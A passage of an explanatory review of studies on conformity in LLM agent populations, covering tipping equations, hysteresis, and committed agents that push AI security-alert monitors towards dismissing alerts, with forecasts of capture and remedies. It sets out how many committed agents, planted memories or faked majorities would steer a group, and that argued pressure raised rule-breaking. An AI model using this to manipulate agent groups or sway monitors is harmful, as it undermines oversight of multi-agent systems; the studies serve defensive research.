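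De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues worked out β and h for each model and each pair and checked which combinations fell inside the boundary. More than 60 per cent of pairs were bistable for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini (labelled "ChatGPT" in the study). The smallest models conformed less and had fewer bistable pairs. GPT-5 mini was among the stronger conformers, so its lower figure presumably reflects firmer leanings on the questions themselves.

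### How large the push must be, and how long it must last

Committed agents change what everyone else sees. Suppose there are z committed agents for every ordinary one, all promoting A. If the ordinary agents have a lean of m, the lean of the whole list, M, is (m + z)/(1 + z). The ordinary agents respond to M, so their own lean settles at tanh[β(M + h)]. Combining the two gives the study's tipping equation:

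M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(1 − M)

If the committed agents promote B, the 1 in the last bracket becomes −1. At the tipping point, the watershed merges with the population's current state. The condition for merging is the same as before, except that the slope β(1 − m²) must now equal 1 + z, where m is the ordinary agents' lean at the tipping point. Neither condition gives z directly, but a computer can easily solve the two together.

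The table below does this for β = 2. It starts from a population settled on B and shows how many committed agents are needed to move it to A, and what happens when those agents leave. These are calculations for a very large population, not experimental results.

| Bias | Committed agents per 100 ordinary ones | As a share of the whole group | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 towards A | 0 | 0% | The population was moving to A anyway |
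| 0.1 towards A | 11 | 10% | It stays on A |
| None | 19 | 16% | It stays on A |
| 0.1 towards B | 28 | 22% | It stays on A |
| 0.3 towards B | 54 | 35% | It returns to B |

The first and last rows are outside the boundary of 0.27. The zero in the first row means the same as the zero for Llama-3.1 in the letter game. In the last row, the committed agents can keep the population on A while they stay, but A is not a stable state without them.

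The fourth row also shows hysteresis, the persistence of a changed state after the pressure that caused it has gone. Installing A against the bias takes 28 committed agents per 100, and A stays in place after they are removed. Restoring B would take about 11 per 100 pushing the other way, fewer than before because the bias now helps.

A population can reach a majority for A and still return to B if the committed agents leave too early. Suppose we add 35 committed agents per 100, somewhat more than the minimum, to the same population with a bias of 0.1 towards B. If all the ordinary agents choose again at the same time in each round, and we ignore chance, support for A among them climbs from 1 per cent to 10, then 15, 19, 23, 28, 34 and 42, and reaches 53 per cent in the eighth round and 70 in the ninth. If the committed agents leave after the eighth round, A has a majority but is still below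 the 60 per cent watershed, so support drops to 47 per cent, then 35, then 16, and the group returns to B. If they leave one round later, support keeps rising without them.

Stronger conformity makes a population harder to tip, and also makes the change harder to reverse. In the calculation with no bias, raising β from 2 to 3 raises the number of committed agents needed to tip the population from 19 per 100 to 32. This complicates a warning in the study by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, who expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because more capable models follow majorities more closely and so have more bistable pairs.

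### What happened when the committed agents left

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested these predictions on live models. In the experiment with 35 committed agents, the 50 ordinary agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The committed agents promoted the second option, and the ordinary agents adopted it and kept it after the committed agents left. In the experiment with 225 committed agents, the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy. The committed agents promoted non-renewable energy, but support for it collapsed after they left, even though they had outnumbered the ordinary agents by more than four to one. The change did not last because the agents' bias on this question was too strong for a second stable state to exist.

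To look for hysteresis more systematically, the researchers slowly reversed the pressure on a population of 50 ordinary agents. They started with 30 additional agents committed to one opinion, removed them in steps, and then added agents committed to the opposite opinion until there were 30 of those. Then they repeated the steps in reverse. If the population had only one resting state for each level of pressure, it should have followed the same path in both directions. With Gemma 3 27B and the gender pair, it flipped at different points on the way out and on the way back in all three cycles. Between those points, the same mix of agents could support either opinion, depending on the population's earlier state.

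A gap like this can also appear if a population responds slowly. After each change in the number of committed agents, the researchers allowed 50 update steps before measuring over another 25. In their main simulations, one step is one agent choosing again. If the steps here were the same, each of the 50 agents had chosen only about once before the measurement began, and some of the gap may be a delay that a longer wait would have shrunk. The experiments in which the committed agents left are better evidence of a lasting change, because one of the two populations went back, which shows that an agent population can recover under these conditions if nothing keeps it in its new state.

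The researchers also compared the flipping points they observed across all nine models with those predicted from β and h. Individual results were scattered, but the averages followed the predictions closely. In some cases, a population of 50 or more tipped when less than 10 per cent of its agents were committed. Someone who can query a model can therefore estimate, before adding any committed agents, how many a takeover would need. The agents respond to the opinions they see, whoever is behind them, so a faked majority should work as well as a real one.

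De Marzo's statement in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that "reversing the conditions that caused the shift does not simply undo it" is true of bistable pairs such as the gender one, but not of the energy pair. Reversing the conditions did undo the energy pair's shift, and by the study's count, GPT-5 mini would behave that way on about 70 per cent of the questions.

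### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a population misaligned when it holds the opposite of what its agents favour by default, that is, when m and h have opposite signs. A population whose agents lean slightly towards cats but end up agreeing on dogs is misaligned in this sense. AI researchers usually use the word for a model whose behaviour departs from what its developers or users intend.

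On many of the political pairs, it is hard to call either side aligned. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and the forms of bias it lists include a model presenting political opinions as its own. Anthropic also wants its Claude models to be even-handed on political topics, though none of them was among the nine tested. By OpenAI's standard, a GPT-5 mini agent that backs gun control and one that backs gun rights are both biased, so a population that moves from one position to the other still fails that standard.

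The agents had to reply with one of the two opinions and could not stay neutral. If a reply matched neither opinion, the software discarded it and left the agent's recorded opinion unchanged. An agent that declined to take sides therefore still counted as supporting the opinion it had last chosen. If refusals were common on some questions, this rule would itself have made existing positions more persistent.

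Some of the pairs do have a better side, such as believing in climate change rather than being sceptical of it. Under the formula, pairs with h near zero are the most vulnerable, and a firm enough lean towards the right answer makes a lasting flip impossible. But the lean has to be firmer than one might expect. At β = 2, a population can get stuck on the wrong side even if an agent facing an evenly divided group would choose the right side up to 74 per cent of the time. At β = 3, where conformity is stronger, that figure is 93 per cent.

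The study's broader claim is that aligning individual models doesn't guarantee that a group of them will be safe. Its results support this claim for opinions, since a developer who tested agents one at a time could find a consistent preference and still see the whole population settle on the opposite. But none of the 100 pairs involved doing anything dangerous or anything the agents had been trained to refuse. The results therefore don't show whether conformity can override a refusal as it overrides a preference, and a model's bias against a forbidden act may well be far too strong for conformity to overcome under realistic conditions.

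### How far the equation can be trusted

Small differences in the prompt's wording can change whether a pair is bistable. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt on three models, for example describing the list as a survey or as a group discussion. The S-shape appeared every time, but β and h shifted enough to have this effect. The share of bistable pairs is therefore a fair indication of how common the problem is in this set-up, but a list of vulnerable questions would be valid only for the prompt used to make it.

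Results also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found almost no effect on the curve between 0.1 and 0.5. Okawa varied it from 0 to 1.5 and found a large effect, with biased consensus forming quickly at low temperatures and much less readily at high ones. The findings may be compatible, because Okawa saw the strongest bias below about 0.5, the range that De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested. If so, all the populations in their 2026 study were in the conditions most favourable to lock-in.

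None of the nine models reasoned much before answering. The researchers switched off the reasoning modes of Gemini and the Qwen3 models and set GPT-5 mini's to minimal. An agent that reasons through a question might give less weight to a list of other agents' opinions, or it might treat the list as evidence and give it more. These experiments don't show which, and the most capable models of late 2026 differ considerably from the ones tested.

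The equation also assumes that every agent sees every other agent. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents that see only their own contacts and decide whether to share a post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the agent almost never did. When 20 of its 100 contacts had, its chance of sharing was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post. P(m) depends only on the proportion, so it would give the agent the same chance of sharing in both cases. Baumann and Starnini could still predict the outcome, but only after measuring the response separately for each number of contacts.

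In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion, which is unsurprising if that minority was below the tipping point, as it may have been. But the rest became much less likely to agree. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from about 91 to 17 per cent with one small model, and from 100 per cent to zero with Llama. This does not fit the magnet equation, in which a minority that is too small to win leaves the majority almost intact. If stubborn agents can leave a population with no settled position, someone who wants to stop a group of agents from functioning may need fewer of them than someone who wants to take it over.

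Bistability also depends on the task. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) put committed agents among AI monitors that reviewed security alerts. Even after thirty rounds of pressure, the population's average behaviour returned close to where it had been.

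## When does a population recover, and can its response be forecast?

A population goes back to its old behaviour if its agents respond to one another too weakly to sustain the new behaviour on their own. Magistrali and Shani found a population like this and used records of its normal operation to predict how far committed agents would shift it. Their best predictions were within one percentage point, but their worst was off by more than 15. All the population results come from one small model.

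### Twelve agents and a security alert

The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and played security analysts. Every agent in a run faced the same alert, about a large data transfer out of a computer system, and could escalate it for investigation or dismiss it as harmless. In each round the software drew 12 pairs of agents at random, so an agent made two decisions per round on average. The points for matching and the five-interaction memory were the same as in the letter game.

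Unlike the letters, the two options were not interchangeable. The prompt described the evidence and told agents to escalate if material uncertainty remained. Most tests used two borderline alerts that differed by a single non-critical log entry. The entry was missing in the incomplete-log alert, while in the complete-log alert it had arrived late and matched the other records.

Agents working alone dismissed the two alerts at similar rates, 39 per cent for the one with the incomplete log and 34 per cent for the one with the complete log. Groups of 12 dismissed the incomplete-log alert about 26 per cent of the time and the complete-log alert about 54 per cent, so testing agents one at a time would have missed a large difference. Neither answer is clearly wrong for these alerts, so the tests measure influence rather than error.

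After 15 normal rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with committed agents that always dismissed the alert.

### Forecasting the effect of committed agents

The forecast starts with how ordinary agents respond to their peers. Magistrali and Shani grouped decisions from the normal rounds by how many of the agent's last five partners had dismissed the alert, then averaged the probability of dismissal in each group. For the incomplete-log alert, the averages for zero to five dismissals were 21, 22, 27, 35, 49 and 66 per cent. The function g(d) gives the average probability of dismissal when an agent remembers d dismissals.

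The next step adds the expected pressure. If k of the N agents are committed and the others dismiss at a rate m, the chance that an ordinary agent's partner dismisses is

φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because an agent cannot be its own partner. If the five remembered partners are independent draws, the chance of remembering exactly d dismissals follows the binomial distribution, as the number of heads in five tosses of a weighted coin does. Averaging the response over all the possible memories gives the rate at which ordinary agents should now dismiss:

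F(m) = Σ C(5, d) × φᵈ × (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ × g(d), summed over d = 0 to 5

Here C(5, d) is the number of ways to arrange d dismissals among five interactions. The forecast is the rate m that satisfies m = F(m), the same kind of resting state as in the earlier equations.

The forecast can be calculated without data from an attack. In the incomplete-log alert, for example, the formula predicts that agents will settle at dismissing about 24.5 per cent of the time when none are committed. If six of the 12 agents are committed to dismissing, a partner initially dismisses 66 per cent of the time, and ordinary agents with memories full of such partners should dismiss 41 per cent of the time. Partners then dismiss more often, which raises the ordinary agents' rate to 46 per cent, then 47, until it levels off just below 48.

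### How accurate were the forecasts?

Magistrali and Shani recorded their predictions before running the attacks. The next table shows results for the complete-log alert. The first three rows come from the original test, which used a slightly simpler formula that let an agent count as its own partner. The other rows come from later tests with groups of up to 48 agents.

| Test | Agents in the group | Committed agents | Predicted dismissals | Observed dismissals |
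|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| Original | 12 | 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Original | 12 | 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Later | 12 | 4 | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| Later | 12 | 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| Later | 24 | 8 | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Later | 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| Later | 48 | 16 | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| Later | 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

In the original test, every forecast was off by less than 0.8 percentage points. The researchers had counted a forecast as successful if it was within five points, but they warn that this threshold is easy to meet, since guessing 65 per cent every time would also have passed. That guess would have been off by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the forecast. Estimates interpolated from attacks with one, three and six committed agents were off by 1.6 to 2.1 points, even though they used data from real attacks. The forecast was therefore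 informative, but its accuracy was partly luck, because two errors partly cancelled. Agents dismissed more often than the curve implied for a given memory, but they remembered fewer dismissals than the formula assumed.

The later predictions were also within five points, but all those for groups under attack were too high, by about 2.5 to 3.3 points. Both sets include a group of 12 with four committed agents, and its observed rate differs by 2.5 points between them. The researchers had changed hardware and software between the two sets, and averaged the results slightly differently. Since two measurements of the same condition can differ by that much, errors below one point are probably not typical.

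The forecast did much worse on the incomplete-log alert. The researchers predicted that, with six committed agents, ordinary agents would dismiss this alert 43 per cent of the time in the last three rounds of a five-round attack, and 48 per cent in the last three of a 30-round attack. The observed rates were 58 and 60 per cent. In normal operation, agents had almost never remembered five dismissals of this alert, so the top of the response curve was estimated from only 11 decisions. This is a general weakness of the method, because records of normal operation cover only situations that normally arise. If a population has a second stable state but never goes near it, those records may contain no sign of that state.

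A count of dismissals also leaves out what the committed agents say. On the incomplete-log alert, three committed agents raised dismissals by 21 points when they added an expert-sounding argument and by 7 when they gave none. Arguments also mattered in a test that explicitly prohibited dismissing an alert while a required record was missing. With no committed agents, the group broke this rule about 1 per cent of the time. Six silent committed agents made no real difference, but six that argued raised the rate to 4.9 per cent, while the forecast stayed at about 1. The opinion pairs in the previous section did not show whether conformity could override a firm prohibition. In this test, the prohibition mostly held even when half the group argued against it.

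The response also has to be measured in the right setting. When Magistrali and Shani estimated it by showing a single agent invented histories, they overestimated the complete-log group's normal dismissal rate by 18 points. Yang (2026) found in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* that one-on-one tests could rank models in reverse order. DeepSeek's model moved furthest towards a single neighbour's opinion, but groups of six DeepSeek agents stayed divided. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved least, and their groups converged. Across 16 models, measuring the pull of a whole group on one agent predicted convergence much better. The response also depends on the topic. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, when one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time. For three other political posts, the rate was at most 23 per cent.

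### What happened when the pressure ended

Magistrali and Shani put six committed agents into groups of 12 for either five or 30 rounds, then replaced them with ordinary agents that had empty memories. They ran each version eight times and averaged the last five of 30 recovery rounds. Five rounds of pressure had raised dismissals of the complete-log alert from 53 to 70 per cent, and they fell back to 53 per cent during recovery. Thirty rounds had raised them from 54 to 66 per cent, and they also fell back to 53. Dismissals of the incomplete-log alert fell further during recovery, from 58 to 25 per cent after five rounds of pressure and from 60 to 23 per cent after 30.

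The length of the attack probably made little difference because each agent remembers only its last five interactions, which are replaced in about two and a half rounds. By the fifth round, most agents remember nothing from before the attack, so they remember no more of the attack at the thirtieth round than at the fifth. The group could still have preserved the change if its members had kept persuading one another, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents did without any memory. But an agent whose last five partners had all dismissed the incomplete-log alert would dismiss it only 66 per cent of the time. According to the formula, even if every agent started out dismissing the alert, the share doing so would fall to 66 per cent, then 41, 29 and 26.

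On the complete-log alert, the slope of the fitted curve F is at most 0.904. A slope that stays below 1 allows only one resting state, for the same reason as when β is below 1 in the magnet equation. However, recalculating the maximum slope from resampled runs gave a range of 0.78 to 1.02, so the data do not quite rule out a second state.

A group counted as "captured" when at least 75 per cent of the ordinary agents' latest decisions were dismissals at the end of three rounds in a row. Because the normal dismissal rate is 54 per cent, a group can be captured by chance, even without a second stable state. This happened to one of eight groups with no committed agents. Captures were hard to predict. A warning based on growing fluctuations, set to give false alarms no more than 10 per cent of the time, came before only one of 18 captures.

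After a capture, the researchers tried three remedies on the complete-log alert, with four runs each. They replaced the committed agents with new ordinary ones, turned them into ordinary agents that kept their memories of the captured state, or removed them and left a group of six. All three remedies ended with an average dismissal rate between 52 and 55 per cent, close to normal. Individual runs were less consistent, as all four replacement runs ended within five points of their own starting level but only one removal run did.

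All 12 groups left the captured state within nine rounds, but the four that had shrunk to six agents crossed the threshold again between rounds 48 and 56. Small groups fluctuate more, so occasional relapses are expected even with a single resting state. If six agents each dismiss independently 54 per cent of the time, five or more will do so together in about 15 per cent of rounds. Chance less convincingly explains why all four groups relapsed within the same nine rounds. None of the other eight groups relapsed, but the researchers followed them for only 55 or 60 rounds, compared with 90 for the groups of six. When they repeated the replacement test with eight new runs, the average again ended in the predicted range, but it never stayed within five points of its starting level for five rounds in a row.

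### Does it help if agents read one another's reasons?

Magistrali and Shani tested whether ordinary agents are harder to win over with a bad argument when they can read why their peers escalated an alert. They added each partner's one-sentence reason to the agent's memory. On the incomplete-log alert, three arguing committed agents raised dismissals from 26 to 47 per cent when ordinary agents' reasons were hidden. When the reasons were visible, dismissals fell from 43 to 41 per cent. The attack had less effect with visible reasons in all eight pairs of runs. But visible reasons also raised dismissals before the attack by 17 points, so the two groups were only six points apart under attack.

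A stricter test used six committed agents on the complete-log alert. After 15 normal rounds, the researchers continued each group both with and without an attack, to separate the effect of the committed agents from the effect of the reasons. They also tried replacing the reasons with random words of the same length. Each kind of run was repeated six times, and the average time to capture counts a group never captured as 60 rounds.

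| What agents saw of ordinary agents' reasons | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals under attack | Increase | Groups captured under attack | Average rounds to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 points | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| The reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 points | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 points | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

Real reasons made the attack much less effective, but capture came 39 rounds sooner than with random words. Most of that gap is probably because random words made the agents more cautious, as they dismissed the alert far less often even without an attack. Hidden reasons are the more practical comparison, and capture came only about three rounds sooner with visible reasons than with hidden ones. In an earlier comparison on the same alert, capture was slower with visible reasons, taking a median of 31 rounds compared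 with 12 without them. Visible reasons therefore seem to weaken an attack's influence but do not reliably keep a group below a given threshold.

The quality of the reasons was also doubtful. Agents gave their answer before the reason, so the reason could not have guided the answer. The software then drew the recorded action at random from the model's probabilities. In 27 per cent of decisions with visible reasons, that action contradicted the reason. The software discarded those reasons and often had the model write new ones to fit the action.

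Another remedy is to let an agent reason before it answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), this cut the rate at which a model went along with a wrong majority from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), instructions to resist peers made models reject correct peers as well as wrong ones. On subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, reasoning was the only remedy that made them better both at resisting wrong peers and at accepting correct ones.

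### Why do some changes last and others fade?

De Marzo and colleagues found lasting changes on some questions, while Magistrali and Shani found none on two alerts. The two studies differed in several ways. Flint and colleagues' word game is a useful third case because it shares features with each of them.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani | Flint and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
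| Memory | None | Five interactions | Five interactions |
| What an agent sees | Everyone else's current position | Its own and its partners' recent choices | Its own and its partners' recent choices |
| Evidence about the right answer | None | A description of the alert | None |
| Points for matching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models | Nine, including Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 |
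| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Two self-sustaining states? | On some questions | Not found | For some word pairs |

Short memory is the weakest explanation. Agents in Flint and colleagues' game had the same short memory and the same points as the security analysts, yet agreement on either word could sustain itself for many combinations of model and word pair. Those agents also saw only a few partners, so that limit does not prevent lock-in either.

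The choice of model is a stronger candidate explanation. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on either side of the gender question, but Llama 3.1 8B returned to the same side from every starting point. Llama was also among the models that conformed least. Magistrali and Shani may therefore have chosen a model that recovers unusually well. But small models can get stuck too. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) used models with three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fewer than Llama's eight billion. Its 30 agents decided whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. Permanent believers brought the group to agreement, and it still agreed after the last of them had gone. The design favoured this outcome, because the prompt reminded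 believers that they already held the belief and described the other agents as undecided, so no agent argued against it.

Evidence in the task could also help a group recover. Yang started groups from different average opinions and checked whether they ended in different places. They did on debatable subjects such as remote work, but on settled ones the result depended on the model. When asked how much of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen groups ended near the correct 71 per cent whether they started at 15 or 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to where they started. Evidence can therefore reduce the influence of a group's starting opinion, but only if the model gives it enough weight. In the security task, the prompt also told agents to use their own judgement, which may have weakened conformity further.

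Temperature may also matter. Magistrali and Shani recalculated the maximum slope of their curve for lower temperatures and got 1.03 at 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2, the setting that De Marzo and colleagues used. A slope above 1 means that a second state can no longer be ruled out, but it does not prove that one exists. Magistrali and Shani did not run any groups at those temperatures.

Longer pressure appeared to have a more lasting effect in He, Shen and colleagues (2026), *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They had 80 agents argue against abortion in a simulated forum of 200 agents modelled on Reddit users. When the 80 left at step 10, opinion quickly moved back, but when they left at step 30, a shift of 5.5 percentage points remained at the end. However, all the simulations stopped at step 50, so opinion had 40 steps to recover in the first case and only 20 in the second.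 Magistrali and Shani's comparison is fairer because they gave both of their groups the same 30 rounds to recover.

Separating the explanations would require changing one feature at a time. A good design would run Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B on both the gender question and a borderline alert, once with a list of everyone's positions and once with a record of five recent partners, keeping temperature and rewards constant. Half of the groups would start unanimous on one side and half on the other, with no committed agents. There would be one resting state if both halves ended in the same place and two if they stayed apart. If only Gemma locked in, and did so on both questions, that would suggest the model was the cause. If both models locked in on the gender question but recovered on the alert, the evidence would be the likelier cause, and removing the description of the alert would test that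 directly.

An experiment could then vary the agents' memory separately. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) did this in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, using a 16-agent naming game in which agents remembered two, five or ten interactions. They found that a longer memory made some networks settle faster and others more slowly, but they did not test whether a change lasted after its cause was removed.

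The main practical obstacle is finding an alert on which each model's answers vary. Magistrali and Shani tried Phi-4, a small Gemma model and two Qwen models, but each was almost certain about nearly every alert, so their answers varied too little to measure how they responded to peers.

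## How much depends on the model, the group's size and who talks to whom?

When agents meet in pairs, larger groups settle on a convention more predictably, and groups above a certain size usually settle on the same one every time. When agents mostly meet within clusters, several conventions can coexist. The model also matters, partly because if training has given it a strong preference for one answer, the group tends to reach that answer wherever it starts. On such questions, the model's developer has more influence over the outcome than any member of the group.

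### Can a group be too large to agree?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found a limit of this kind in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the 2026 *Science Advances* version of the 2024 study that first fitted the magnet equation to language models. As in the later study of opinion pairs, the agents had no memory and saw everyone else's current choice, but the options were two meaningless letters, "k" and "z". Half the agents started on each letter, and the software kept swapping the letters at random so that a preference for either one would cancel out.

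In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, conformity strength (β) fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues link this decline to the social framing of the prompt rather than to miscounting, because the models did about as well on simple counting tasks with long lists as with short ones.

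Larger groups also need more conformity to become unanimous. In the magnet equation, an agent that sees everyone else on A still picks B with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 1.8 per cent when β is 2. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at a time and often has none, while a group of 1,000 has about 20 and is almost never unanimous. To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β has to be above ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. The model's β falls as the group grows, so the largest group that can agree is the one at which β has fallen to ½ ln N.

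| Model | Largest group that can agree | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 1,000 | Over 3.5 |

The figure for Claude is only a lower bound, because its β was still well above the requirement in the largest group tested.

These limits apply to unanimity, which a convention doesn't require. A group of a thousand agents with a β of 2 that starts evenly split would soon have about 98 per cent on one option and would stay there. For anyone trying to steer a group, the more important threshold is a β of 1, below which no majority can sustain itself. Above it, a group too large for unanimity can still lock in to one option with a few dissenters.

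The agents had no memory, so the dissenters in oversized groups changed from one moment to the next. The University of Konstanz's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* wrongly describes these groups as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents did split into ever smaller groups, but only because the researchers' software separated the two sides whenever a group failed to agree. The press release also compares the limits on group size with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom someone can supposedly keep up a relationship. But no people took part in the experiment, and keeping up relationships is a different task from choosing between k and z.

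### Why do larger groups become more predictable?

Llama 3 70B's limit of 30 agents does not hold when agents meet in pairs. In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, groups of 200 agents running the same model agreed on a letter. The agents earned points for matching and had a memory, which may have helped them agree. Each agent also saw only its own last few interactions, so it had no more to read in a larger group.

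In this pairwise setting, group size affects which convention wins. Flint and colleagues simulated agents choosing between two words, using response probabilities extracted from four models. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between one pair, "White" and "African", but among groups that reached consensus, "African" won 60 per cent of the time with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with a hundred and every time with a thousand.

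Small groups are less predictable because chance has more influence on their early choices. If ten agents each pick one of two words at random, the split is typically about 16 percentage points from even. With a thousand agents, it is only about 1.6 points. A slight but systematic pull towards one word is therefore easily lost among ten agents but decisive among a thousand. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* had already found such a pull in how models respond to their own history.

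The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. It was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also reverse the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay", so someone who tested the model alone or in a group of four would have predicted the wrong winner for a large deployment. For two word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to agree at all.

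Flint and colleagues also let agents give short reasons for their choices, and bias still grew with group size. They could test this only in smaller groups, because running live conversations takes much more computation than drawing from stored probabilities.

Even when one word wins every run, the other may also be stable. In that case, it loses only because a group that starts from scratch never gets close enough to adopting it. Committed agents could get the group to adopt that word and then leave, and the group would keep using it. Anagnou and Salge don't count an outcome as a norm if repeated runs always produce it. But agents in such a group still use the winning word because the others do, and the other word would also have worked, so the winning word is still a convention in the looser sense.

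Someone trying to influence a small new group may therefore need only a few early successes, because luck would otherwise decide which convention the group adopts. In a large group, they would have to overcome the model's own bias. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) adds that when agents adapt more strongly to what they hear, they reach agreement faster, but the outcome depends more on luck because a weak bias has less time to take effect.

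### Are stronger models easier to steer?

Stronger models seem better at agreeing on arbitrary choices. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, the largest group that could agree grew roughly exponentially with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But stronger conformity also makes a settled group harder to move to a different choice, so a group that agrees easily may still be hard to steer.

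Outside such abstract choices, the link between capability and conformity is weak. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested agents in scenarios from areas such as work and education. GPT-4o-mini, the least capable model, conformed least, at 64 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the most capable, conformed 79 per cent of the time, less than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, at 92 per cent. The paper suggests that training methods explain the differences, though it reports no experiment that varied them.

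The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varied by model in Bin Tareaf's naming game. Two models abandoned their convention when 20 per cent of the agents were committed to another name, while five needed 30 per cent or more. Two others kept their convention at every share tested.

Knowledge protects a model from group pressure when there is a right answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* compared how 23 models responded to a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the models gave in much less often in subjects they knew well (a correlation of −0.92), but a model's size did not predict how often it gave in. The models conformed most when they had no way to check the answer. A pure convention has no right answer to check, so this protection is missing.

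A group of different models tends to adopt the convention of its strongest model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put three models from one family into groups of 24, such as eight agents each on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They assigned each model a meaningless label and started each agent's memory with 20 entries showing its model's label. Agents then took turns as speaker and listener, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups with two models and two labels, the stronger model's label won 67 per cent of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 per cent for Claude and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5.

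Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how consistently a model repeats the most common label in its memory. Suppose 12 of the 20 entries in an agent's memory show its original label. An agent that reflects its memory will say that label 60 per cent of the time, while one that amplifies the majority might say it 90 per cent of the time. The second agent keeps its label for longer, and its partners keep hearing it. The researchers call this trait assertion strength and put it at 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model, 3.19 for the middle one and 2.52 for the smallest. They estimated it from the same runs it is meant to explain, so the match between strength and winning is weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate test, three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of runs, which is not clearly different from chance.

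Leading and following may therefore come from the same trait. The researchers put the labels in the strong models' memories, and those models repeated them more faithfully than the weaker ones did. This suggests that someone who can write to the strongest agents' memories could steer a mixed group without any committed agents. In the three-model groups, the strongest model made up a third of the agents, so it remains unclear whether a few strong agents could lead many weaker ones.

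### When does a population split into local conventions?

A population can split between conventions when agents mostly meet others in their own cluster. Suppose an agent has three partners, two inside its cluster who say "blip" and one outside who says "dax". If it meets all three equally often, says the word it remembers hearing most often and settles ties at random, it will say "dax" 33 per cent of the time with a memory of two interactions. That falls to 21 per cent with a memory of five and 14 per cent with a memory of ten. A longer memory therefore makes the agent more likely to use its own cluster's word, so the split lasts longer.

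Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found much the same in their 16-agent naming game. Every agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had three neighbours, but the researchers arranged the links in eight ways. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, had short paths between any two agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths. They ran each network 18 times with each of three memory lengths, for 432 runs in all, and each run had 1,600 pairings.

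The centralised networks had more competing letters still in use at every memory length, and a longer memory increased the number in both types of network. The time to settle depended on both network type and memory length, as the next table shows. A network had settled when the number of letters in use stopped changing much, even if several were left.

| Memory | Decentralised: pairings until settled | Centralised: pairings until settled |
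|---|---|---|
| 2 interactions | 419 | 926 |
| 10 interactions | 615 | 190 |

The quickest groups to settle were thus the ones with clusters and long memories, and they settled into disagreement.

An operator who monitors only whether pairs of agents work well together could easily miss such a split, because most pairs still match. A network of 16 agents with three neighbours each has 24 links. If only two links join the two halves of the network, and each half settles on a different letter, the other 22 links still match, or 92 per cent. With a memory of five or ten, the final match rate in the centralised networks was about 90 per cent.

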